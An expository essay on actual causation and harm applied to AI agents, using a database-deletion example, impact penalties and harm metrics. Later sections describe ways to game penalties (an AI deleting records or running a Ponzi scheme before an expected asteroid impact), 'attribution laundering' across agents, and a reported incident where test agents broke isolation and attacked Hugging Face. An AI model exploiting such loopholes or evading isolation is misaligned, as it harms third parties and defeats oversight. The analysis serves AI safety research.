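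Now suppose the log has only one possible entry, "deleted by B without A". The loss occurs if A sends its command or if this entry appears. If we hold fixed that the entry didn't appear and remove A's command, the records survive, so A is a cause. Removing B's command changes nothing, so B is now neither a cause nor part of one, even though the deletion itself is the same. These are the equations of the preemption model with p merged into a.

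Halpern discusses the same pattern with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist start together, and considers it a strength. A model with a variable for the mechanism suits someone who cares about the mechanism. Someone who only wants to know whether lightning was involved will build a model that tracks lightning. This is reasonable when an investigator chooses the question openly and reports the model with the answer, but less reassuring when the operator of one of the agents designs the log.

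The choice of variables is easier to defend in the preemption version, because p and q stand for physical events that other people can check, namely which command reached the data and when. Leaving them out would omit something that happened, whereas adding "deleted by B without A" to a model of a true tie would single out B for no reason in the facts.

### Trains that take the other track

Even a model with all the right variables can give a strange result. An engineer flips a switch, so an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Most people would deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival, but the flip is an actual cause in a model with one variable for the train taking the left track and another for it taking the right. If we hold fixed that the train didn't take the left track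 and then unflip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives.

The equations are the same as in the preemption version once B has scheduled its job. The flip corresponds to A's command, the right-hand track to A's deletion, and the left-hand track to B's. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore give the same answer for the engineer and for A, although we want different answers. Andreas and Guenther (2022) call this a failure of principle. They argue that counterfactual accounts solve preemption and overdetermination with a strategy that gives wrong results for switches. They offer an analysis that they say avoids this problem.

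Halpern replies that causal judgments also depend on what is normal. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank possible worlds by normality, and accept a witness only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A world where the switch points left and the train fails to go left is less normal than ours, so the engineer's flip no longer counts as a cause. The ranking also handles a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. Holding the poison fixed would make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, but it requires a world where the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote. That world contradicts the story, so the ranking excludes it.

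The same reasoning also challenges the verdict that A's command was a cause. The witness for A is a world in which B's job runs on a full table and deletes nothing. If that world is abnormal too, A's command no longer counts as a cause. One can reply that this world is not so abnormal, because scheduled jobs crash, lose their permissions or get cancelled, and thrown rocks miss, whereas trains don't ignore the switch. I find this reply persuasive for an ordinary backup, but less so as the backup becomes more reliable.

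 If B's job could not have failed, the ranking excuses A, and the answer is again the one the but-for test gave.

### Everyone who did nothing

Lewis counted absences as causes, so on his view the loss of the records has a great many causes. Nobody cancelled A's command at 9:59, nobody made a backup copy, and nobody withdrew A's permission to delete. In the version where A acts alone, the loss depends on each of these omissions. The usual objection, called profligate causation, is that common sense rejects such a long list. Baltimore argues that the list also conflicts with Lewis's own metaphysics.

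Halpern's definition has the same problem once the model includes omissions. Let c be 1 if an administrator cancels A's command, so that p = min(a, 1 − c). In the preemption version, holding q at 0 and setting c to 1 saves the records, so the administrator's inaction is a cause alongside A's command. Leaving c out of the model avoids this, but the result then depends again on the choice of variables. Normality gives a more principled way to decide which omissions count. If the administrator's duties include checking deletions, a world where the check happens is quite normal, so the omission counts. A colleague in another department could also have logged in and intervened, but that omission doesn't count because a world where they do so is much less normal.

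### Backups that started first

B's job was due five minutes after A's command. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) shows that a preempted cause can also come before the actual one when quantities change continuously. In the paper's example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe bursts at 5 seconds, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees a second. At 15 seconds the cooling system fails, and the rate increases to 100 degrees a second. The core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds, and the pipe is repaired at 26 seconds.

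Khan and colleagues define the primary cause as the action that started the process under way when the outcome occurred, which here is the cooling failure. If the repair came at 40 seconds instead, the burst pipe alone would have taken the core past 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds, even without the cooling failure. The burst pipe would then be a backup that had already been running for ten seconds when the cooling failed.

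Their modified but-for test replaces the cause, and every action whose effect it preempted, with actions that do nothing. The cause passes the test if the outcome then doesn't occur or the remaining sequence of actions becomes impossible. Halpern's method keeps B's job in place but holds it ineffective, while this test removes the job. Both methods identify A as the cause in the preemption version. But Khan and colleagues prove that an outcome has at most one primary cause, so their definition can't treat two simultaneous deletions as equal causes.

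### The cost of the search

Finding a witness can require trying a very large number of combinations. Under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the model grows. The problem is even harder under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions.

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present what they describe as the first method guaranteed to list every actual cause of an outcome. It first collects the combinations of values under which the outcome would not have happened, then looks for ones that fit the facts held fixed. For Suzy and Billy, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit, each with Billy's miss as the witness. In the worst case the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that feed into the outcome, because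 each variable can belong to the candidate, to the witness or to neither. With 14 such variables, that is about 4.8 million checks, but in practice the method skips most of them. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, it handled all 390 random test models of up to 15 variables and ran out of memory at 16.

A log of a working day on a shared database could easily need more than 16 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore give up the search for a single witness. They sample many possible witnesses, weight them, and score a candidate by how often the outcome depends on it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The weights also allow for degrees of causation. Suppose a man drops a match two hundred feet from a gas station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the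 pumps. He is an actual cause of the fire, as someone who drops a match beside the pumps would be, but the weights can give his act a lower score. Sampling can miss the only witness that matters. In the preemption version, A would score zero if no sampled witness held q fixed.

### Penalizing an AI for what it caused

Designers could replace the usual impact penalty with one that counts the records whose loss A's own actions caused. The table shows this penalty, in records, alongside the stepwise penalty that compares every later moment with inaction.

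| Version | A's penalty compared with inaction | A's penalty for causes only | A's penalty for causes and parts of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint necessity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Preemption | 4.9 | 100 | 100 |

B's penalty equals A's under joint necessity and overdetermination, and is 0 in the other two rows.

The preemption row changes the most. With the earlier reward of 10 and penalty of 0.5 per record, A now scores −40 for deleting the records instead of about 7.6, so it doesn't delete them. A no longer needs to predict whether B's job will run, so a mistake about B can't make deletion look harmless. The length of the time steps also no longer matters.

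The overdetermination row shows that the penalty has to include parts of causes. Otherwise two copies of the same AI, each expecting the other to delete the records, would both delete them without penalty. If parts count, each copy scores −40 for deleting, whatever it expects the other to do. The excessive caution under joint necessity remains, because each agent is still penalized for the whole loss.

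Holding A responsible for a loss that was coming anyway seems right when B's job was a mistake that someone might have caught, or when A has only a rough idea of what B will do. It seems wrong when B's job was an authorized cleanup and A just did it early. Holding A responsible in that case usually does little harm, though, because A can avoid causing the loss by waiting five minutes and letting B delete the records.

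The objections to the definition also apply to the penalty. If A moves B's job to another server, and the job still deletes the same records at the same time, A is in the position of the engineer at the switch. Without a ranking by normality, A is penalized for all 100 records. If the model includes a variable for A cancelling B's job, A becomes a cause of the loss by doing nothing. A then has a reason to cancel authorized cleanups, much as agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. Designers could avoid this incentive by never penalizing the no-op.

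The case is harder when A can't wait. Suppose a failing disk will destroy 1,000 records at 10:05, and A can copy 900 of them to safety if it first wipes the other 100 to make room. The owner then loses five minutes' use of those 100 records. If the penalty is measured against inaction, it covers 4.9 records, or about 2.5 points, and a reward of 10 for the rescue is enough to make A act. Under the penalty for actual causes, A loses 50 points for the 100 records it wiped, so it does nothing and the owner loses all 1,000. Designers could exempt losses that were certain to happen anyway, but A would then again have to judge for itself how certain B's job was.

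## Harm to someone who would have been harmed anyway

Under Halpern's definition, A's command causes the loss in the preemption version, but an agent can cause a deletion without harming anyone, so harm needs its own definition. The most widely accepted one, the counterfactual comparative account, uses the but-for test again. On this account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

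### An argument that nobody harmed the owner

Suppose the owner cares only about how many records she still has at the end of the day. In the preemption version, the comparative account then supports the following argument.

1. An act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it.
2. Without A's command, B's job would have deleted the records at 10:05, and the owner would have been no better off.
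3. Without B's job, A's command would still have deleted the records, and the owner would have been no better off.
4. Nobody else did anything that led to the loss.
5. So nobody harmed the owner.

The argument also works for overdetermination. Under joint necessity, steps 2 and 3 are false, and each agent harmed the owner by 100 records.

If the owner also cares when she loses the records, step 2 is false, but then the only harm A did her is the lost five minutes. Another response is that A and B harmed her together, although neither did so alone. That sounds plausible for two simultaneous deletions but odd in the preemption version, where B's job deleted nothing.

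*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighboring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so on the comparative account the drone did not harm them.

### Dropping the concept, or defining it by cause

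The philosopher Ben Bradley counts preemption as one of two very serious problems for the comparative account. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The other problem is that the account treats every failure to benefit someone as a harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

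Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved notions. For the database, this would mean reporting that A's command destroyed the records, that it brought the loss forward by five minutes, and whether A had permission, without adding that A harmed anyone. Dropping the word is difficult because laws use it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

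Causal accounts keep the concept and reject step 1. On these accounts, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for her. In one common version, a state is a harm for her if she would have been better off without it. A's command caused the records to be missing, and the owner would have been better off if they were not missing, so A harmed her. B's plans don't matter because the owner's situation is compared with one in which the records are not missing, rather than one in which A never gave the command.

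*Causal Accounts of Harming*, by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, examines many variants of the causal account and raises counterexamples. In one, as Beckers and colleagues report it, Barney has a painful disease. He takes one pill on Monday and declines a second on Tuesday. He is partly cured, but both pills together would have cured him completely. Monday's pill caused his partial cure, and he would have been better off completely cured. The causal account therefore implies that Monday's pill harmed him, although nothing would have helped him without it.

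Other versions require a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or death. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not bad in itself.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and his coauthors keep the comparative account but make the comparison explicit. Their definition needs a causal model, a utility function U for the person affected, and a default action, which need not be doing nothing. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

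h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

Here P(y* | a, y) is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default action would have led to y*. The sum runs over all possible outcomes y*. If the default would certainly have led to one outcome, the harm is how much better off the person would have been, or zero if she would have been no better off.

They illustrate the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent with an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but doctors prefer treatment 1. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies on it would have died untreated. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of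 the 20 percent it kills would have recovered without it. The survival rates are equal because treatment 2 also saves 40 percent of patients who would otherwise have died, compared with 30 percent for treatment 1, and this offsets the harm.

An AI that maximizes survival is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore give the AI the objective U − λh, where h is harm and λ sets how much extra weight it receives. Unlike the impact penalties described earlier, the harm term counts only losses to the person whose utility is U. Using a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

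In their example of preemption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. If the default is that Alice doesn't steal them, the formula gives a harm of zero, because Eve would have stolen them instead. Richens and his coauthors reply that people who say Alice harmed Bob mean the direct harm, which excludes the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve did. To calculate it, they hold Eve's behavior as it actually was (she stole nothing) and suppose that Alice refrained. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the direct harm is their full value. Holding Eve's inaction fixed is the same step as holding fixed that B's job deleted nothing.

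The definition doesn't determine whether to calculate the direct harm or the total harm, which includes every effect of the act. Richens and his coauthors show why with two cases that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies quickly. Intuitively, Alice's theft harms Bob and the shooting doesn't. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent what Eve would have done.

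### Harm as causing something worse than a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reject step 1 and instead build on the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause. They compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that doesn't have to result from any particular action. In their account, an act harms a person if it meets two conditions.

1. The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
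2. The act, rather than some alternative act, caused that outcome rather than a better one for the person.

The default utility resolves the golf clubs case. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so his default is having none, and Batman didn't harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's regular caddy and had received a new set every season, his default would include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

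Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u′) − u).

Here u is the person's actual utility, d is the default utility, and u′ is her utility in the better outcome. If there are several better outcomes, the largest result counts. For harm to many people, they argue that adding up the individual amounts can be misleading. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they are a random sample.

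In the database case, suppose the owner's utility is the number of records she has at the end of the day, the default action is sending no command, and the default utility is 100. The table gives the harm from A's act under each account, in records.

| Version | Total harm, against a default action | Direct harm, against a default action | Harm by actual cause, against a default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
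| A alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint necessity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption | 0 | 100 | 100 |

B's scores equal A's under joint necessity and overdetermination, and are 0 in the other two rows.

In the preemption version, the accounts agree if we calculate the direct harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeler who can choose which effects to include can tailor the result. Their own definition doesn't need that choice, because it covers all the facts that we may hold fixed.

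Measuring direct harm doesn't help with overdetermination, because A's command doesn't affect B's, so there is no such effect to exclude. Harm by actual cause is also 0 for each agent, because each command is only part of a cause, though the two commands together harm the owner. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, each command would count as harming her.

### Harm that prevents something worse

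A penalty on actual causes stopped A from wiping 100 records to save the other 900 from the failing disk. Beckers and colleagues add a third condition for strict harm, that the alternative act would not in fact have left the person worse off. Wiping the 100 records harms the owner, because we may hold fixed that the disk failure destroyed none of her records. It isn't strict harm, because without the wipe she would have lost everything. A's deletion in the preemption version is still strict harm, since without it the owner would have been equally badly off, not worse off. A penalty on strict harm would therefore allow the rescue and still penalize the preemptive deletion in full.

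Whether an AI strictly harms someone can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. If its only alternative in the model is to do nothing, it harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding the alert to the model makes steering into the fence a strict harm.

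Strict harm also gives the wrong answer for the thief who takes $1 and thereby prevents a theft of $2. Likewise, suppose A deletes 50 of an owner's 100 records for its own purposes, and the command happens to lock out B's job, which would have deleted all of them. A hasn't strictly harmed the owner, even though it saved the other 50 only by accident.

### Who chooses the default?

In the preemption version, A's operator could claim that the default action was the deletion itself, because A was following its schedule. Both total and direct harm would then be zero, because the deletion would be compared with itself. If A's job was to guard the table, the default would be to cancel B's job, and the total harm would be 100 even without excluding any effects. Beckers and colleagues object to using recommended actions as defaults, giving the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug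 and causes a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that no treatment is the natural default when asking whether the drug harmed the patient.

Whether A harmed the owner can depend just as much on the default utility. Suppose her storage contract ends at 10:05, and she would like to keep the records but has no claim to them after that. The default for the end of the day is then 0, so A didn't harm her by deleting them early, although it caused the loss. If the contract guaranteed her 60 of the records, the harm would be 60. A penalty on every loss that A causes wouldn't distinguish these cases. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about defaults with a diner who leaves no tip. The waiter's default includes a tip in the United States but not in much of Europe.

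A default utility is set for the person affected, while a default action is set for each agent, which matters when agents have different duties. Suppose B alone deletes the records, and A could have locked the table but had no duty to do so. For B to have harmed the owner, the owner's default utility must be higher than her utility after the deletion. A's inaction also caused that outcome, so A harmed her too. With default actions, A's default is to do nothing, so A did her no harm.

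Richens and his coauthors extend this objection with the example of a drowning soldier. His officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. To count the sniper's shot as a harm, the default must be that the soldier lives. But if we hold fixed that the other sniper didn't fire, the soldier would have lived if the officer had swum out. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although swimming out could not have saved him. We hold the same kind of fact fixed to show that A's deletion was harmful, so it is hard to revise the definition to avoid the verdict about the officer and keep the one about A.

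The accounts also give different figures for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and his coauthors calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 percent, instead of 0 and 10 percent. The 16 percent die on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and his coauthors object that medicine normally compares a drug with no treatment, and on that comparison treatment 1 harms nobody.

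The 20 percent are the patients who have a fatal allergic reaction to treatment 2. If recovery without treatment, response to treatment 1 and the allergy are independent, as in Richens's model, half of these patients (10 percent of the total) would have recovered untreated. Another 6 percent of the total would have survived only on treatment 1. The remaining 4 percent would have died whatever the doctor did, so they were not harmed under any version of the but-for test. They are like the database owner under preemption, because the treatment killed them before the disease could.

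### Comparing several options, and inferring harm from behavior

Work from 2025 and 2026 raises problems with comparing actions in pairs. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the proportion of people who do worse under the action with the better average outcome than under the alternative. This rate can be high if the action's effects vary a lot between people. The paper uses it to keep a learning system from adopting overly aggressive policies.

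Comparing treatments in pairs can fail to produce a ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments, in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. This can happen, for example, when there are three equally common types of patient. The first type does best on treatment X, then Y, then Z. The second does best on Y, then Z, then X, and the third on Z, then X, then Y. Switching everyone from X to Y makes two-thirds of them worse off, and so does switching from Y to Z or from Z back to X. Comparing all three treatments with the same default would remove the cycle, but the ranking could then depend on the default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking but doesn't distinguish the patients a treatment kills from those the disease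 kills.

If the default affects the result this much, an operator has a reason to choose a flattering one after the fact. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the side effects of AI agents, addresses this by writing the default into the contract in advance. For each action, the default is the alternative that serves the same purpose with the least external commitment. Fixing the default in advance doesn't solve preemption, though. If A's default for freeing space were to compress the records, B's job would still delete them at 10:05, and the total harm from A's deletion would still be zero.

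*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an outsider observing an AI's behavior can only infer a range for how much harm the AI believes it is causing, even if the AI correctly predicts the overall effects of each of its decisions. Harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under the default, and nobody observes both outcomes. Suppose an AI prescribes a treatment, and everyone knows that 20 percent of patients die on it and 50 percent die untreated. Perhaps all of those who die on the treatment would have recovered without it, or perhaps none would have, so the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. An AI could prescribe the treatment equally often whichever extreme it believed.

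## Outcomes that depend on a group and on no single member

The group effect of a set of agents is how much the outcome changes when the whole set is removed. In the overdetermination version of the database example, the group effect is 100 records for A and B as a pair and 0 for each alone.

### Parfit's two killers

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. In another, X poisons him, and Y kills him before the poison can. The first is overdetermination and the second is preemption, with Y in the role of A. In both cases, the man would still have died if either X or Y had done nothing.

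Parfit claimed that X and Y together harm the victim, and that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

This raises the question of which acts belong to the set. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, so the three of them seem to qualify as a harmful group even if Astaire was only dancing somewhere else. Parfit counted only the smallest such group. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state the resulting rule for events in general, with two conditions for when several events together harm a person.

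1. She would have been better off if none of them had occurred.
2. No smaller selection from them meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes Astaire just as Halpern's third condition excludes a sneeze from the causes of a fire. In the database example, the smallest group is A and B together under both overdetermination and preemption. Under joint necessity, A alone and B alone are each a smallest group, so the pair is not.

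### Harm done together

Carlson and his coauthors think the rule gives the wrong result in cases of joint necessity. In their example, two people each inject a man with a substance. Each substance is harmless alone, but the mixture kills him. The rule implies that each injection harmed him but that the two didn't harm him together, although this looks like a clear case of people harming someone together.

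The philosopher Neil Feit has proposed a broader rule, under which a set of events also harms a person if it combines several smallest groups. The two injections then count as a harmful pair. Feit made the change because of a case like this one. Suppose the database deletes the owner's records if at least two of three agents, A, B and C, confirm the deletion, and all three do. Removing any two agents would save the records, but removing only one would not. The smallest groups are therefore the three possible pairs, and Feit wants to say that all three agents together also harmed the owner.

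Combining groups leads to a contradiction. Carlson and his coauthors imagine a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured it with no side effects, but two also give him mild heartburn. Each pill harmed him, because without it he would still have taken the other and had neither headache nor heartburn. On Feit's broader rule, the two pills together harmed him. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so if we define benefit as the mirror image of harm, the pair also benefited him overall. Nothing can leave a person both worse off and better off overall. Feit's final version combines only groups that do equal amounts of harm, but this doesn't help, since the two pills can be equally harmful.

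Another objection applies to the narrow rule as well. Suppose X shoots a man dead, and Y, who would have killed him if X had not, then shoots the body. The smallest group contains both X and Y, although Y's bullet did not kill him. B is in the same position in the preemption version of the database example. We can therefore infer little about what an agent did from its membership in a harmful group, and a method that penalized every member would penalize B for a job that deleted nothing.

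*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson 2018) rejects plural harm altogether. In its example, a journal rejects a paper if either of two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. Each reviewer would have recommended rejection whatever the other did. So if they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. The pair of recommendations therefore made no difference to the author. Petersson thinks the idea of plural harm looks attractive because we mistake "not both" for "neither".

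A structural model removes this ambiguity because we have to say which variables we are setting to 0. Setting a and b both to 0 gives the "neither" answer, and the group effect is 100 by definition. Petersson could accept that number and still deny that it measures harm. The useful comparison depends on what somebody could have done. An administrator could have saved the records only with the power to revoke both agents' permissions at once.

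Petersson also notes that accomplices are different, because if they had not both acted, often neither would have. Two copies of the same AI are more like accomplices than independent reviewers. They may never communicate, but a change in training that stopped one from deleting the records would probably have stopped the other. In that case, the developer's choice about training makes a difference of 100, although neither copy's command does.

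### Blame without a difference

Parfit's claim about wrongness can be true even if Petersson is right about harm, since there may be other reasons to blame someone for taking part. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for everything the group does, no matter how much difference that person made.

Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, think Kutz's principle holds people accountable for too much. In one of their cases, three siblings set out to protect a younger one from a bully. Two of them tell him off, and the oldest, to the others' surprise, beats him up. Under Kutz's principle, all three are accountable for the beating. Collins and de Haan propose instead that blame should extend further the more the members share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. Each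 member is to blame for everything the group did when all these links are at their strongest, and only for a separate portion when there are none.

If A and B are strangers, there are no such links, and each is to blame for a portion of the loss. But it isn't clear what a portion would be when either command was enough to destroy all 100 records. If they had agreed to send the two commands together so that each could use the other's command as an excuse, the links would be strong and both would be to blame for the whole loss. The but-for test gives 0 for each person in both cases.

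### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein make use of the difference between a group's effect and its members' effects. Suppose a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. An AI with an impact penalty would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is an enormous change. So they split the job between two AIs, Alice, who supplies the x-coordinate, and Bob, who supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's objective counts only the worlds where Bob is off, and in those worlds she should give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact. Bob's objective is the same with the roles reversed.

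If Bob is off, the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so the asteroid hits whether or not Alice gives the right answer. If "the asteroid hit" is the only variable on the list, the penalty term R is therefore 0. If Alice's objective took into account that Bob is on, R would be 1, because the asteroid would hit without Alice's answer and miss with it. But the objective gives no weight to worlds where Bob is on, so Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still give the coordinate. Both AIs answer correctly, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

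Alice and Bob's joint effect is huge, but the design is meant to allow only this one effect. Escaping onto the internet would change a great deal even in a world without Bob, so Alice would still be penalized for it.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching Bob work, and would need stranger and stranger explanations for what it saw. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI work out general ideas of low impact, such as not taking over the world, while assuming the other is off. A subagent could then apply those ideas in the real world. But under that assumption, a rule like "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also counts as low impact. They know of no easy way to separate such artificial rules from natural ones.

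Readers who discussed the idea online also pointed out that Alice might think the engineers could get the y-coordinate some other way. If Alice puts the chance of that at 1 percent, R is 0.01 instead of 0, and a heavy enough penalty would make Alice withhold the answer. One reader asked why Alice needs to hear about Bob, since an AI that simply supplied one coordinate would be in the same position.

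Another reader pointed out that Alice expects the asteroid to hit, so damage that would appear only after the impact doesn't count. Alice could start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, taking money only from people who wouldn't want it back before the impact. This is preemption again, with the asteroid as the backup cause. If the impact were due on Friday, Alice could delete the owner's records on Thursday and incur a penalty for one day's loss. The laser would then deflect the asteroid, but the records would be permanently lost.

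The scheme does on purpose what Armstrong and Levinstein feared a series of low-impact AIs might do by accident. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the others, which they call a patch. They add that people keep patching an idea until they can no longer think of reasons why it is unsafe, which doesn't make it safe.

The patch misses the deletion that needs two confirmations out of three. With the ordinary baseline, A's penalty is 0, because B's and C's confirmations are enough without A's. With the patch, A calculates as if B and C were off, and because a single confirmation deletes nothing, the penalty is again 0. The same holds for B and C, so all three can confirm the deletion without penalty. A penalty that also covers parts of causes applies to all three, because any two of the confirmations together are an actual cause of the loss under Halpern's definition.

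### A number for the group's share

Someone who wanted to destroy the records without any agent being a but-for cause could spread the job over several agents on purpose. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this attribution laundering. They propose a design for recording what AI agents do, so that investigators can later replay an incident with some of the agents suppressed. For any set of agents S, let v(S) be the amount by which the probability of the harm falls when the replay suppresses all of S. Their measure, the synergy residual, is

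ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all).

The numerator is the effect of removing every agent at once minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The value of ρ can't exceed 1, has no lower limit, and is undefined if removing every agent would not reduce the harm. The table gives ρ for the four versions of the database example, for the two-of-three deletion, and for a case in which the deletion needs confirmation from A and from at least one of B and C, and all three confirm.

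| Version | v(all) | Sum of v(each) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint necessity | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Overdetermination | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, with either B or C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A high ρ means that the group made a difference but no agent made much difference alone. Spreading a harmful act over more agents therefore pushes ρ toward 1, which an investigator can detect. When several agents are each necessary for the outcome, ρ is negative and falls as their number grows. For example, a chain of ten agents, each of which could have stopped the harm, gives −9. Suppressing idle bystanders changes nothing, so they don't affect ρ and nobody has to decide beforehand which agents belong to the group.

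ρ has the same value for overdetermination and preemption because it uses only the results of removing agents. (If B's job had only a 90 percent chance of running, removing A would reduce the probability of the loss by 0.1, and ρ would be 0.9.) HANSARD includes a separate step for finding actual causes, based on Halpern's definition, which replays the incident while holding some events as they were. That step would identify A as the cause under preemption and find no single cause under overdetermination.

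The last row of the table is more troubling because the value 0 suggests that A did everything, as in the first row, although the records would have survived if B and C had both refused. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves when some agents are redundant and others are necessary. They also warn that engineers often add redundant agents to keep a service running, so an alarm for laundering could go off constantly in such systems.

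HANSARD's inventors have not built the system or tested ρ on real incidents. They think the largest gap is in knowing when a replay is valid. If a company updates the model behind an agent without announcing it, a replay may show what a different agent would have done.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

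The attack would not have happened without the 1,200 agents, so the whole attack was an effect of the group. It is harder to say whether removing any one agent would have mattered, but for most of them it probably would not have. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in quickly, so removing one would still have left hundreds. At least one agent decided not to take part, and the attack went ahead without it.

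A few agents had larger roles. One founded the message board, but agents had set up another board about five hours earlier, so they might well have found each other without the later one. A second agent coordinated much of the work. It sent perhaps 20 percent of the assignments on the board on July 9, but about 5 percent by July 11, when the attack began, partly because other coordinators had become more active. A third agent found the first way in, and hundreds switched to the attack after a fourth confirmed the discovery. If the third agent had not been running, another might have found the same way in hours later, or none might have.

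On July 12, a large number of runs ended, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR gives the agents' failure to find what they were looking for as a second reason for the drop, so the drop may not mean that the coordinators as a group were necessary.

The attack probably involved both redundant and necessary agents, a mix that ρ handles badly. If none of the 700 was necessary, ρ would be 1. If three were each necessary and none of the other 697 made a difference individually, ρ would be 1 − 3 = −2, the same as for a chain of only three agents. An outside investigator couldn't currently use replays to find out which agents were necessary, because OpenAI has deactivated the model behind about 95 percent of them and restricted access to it.

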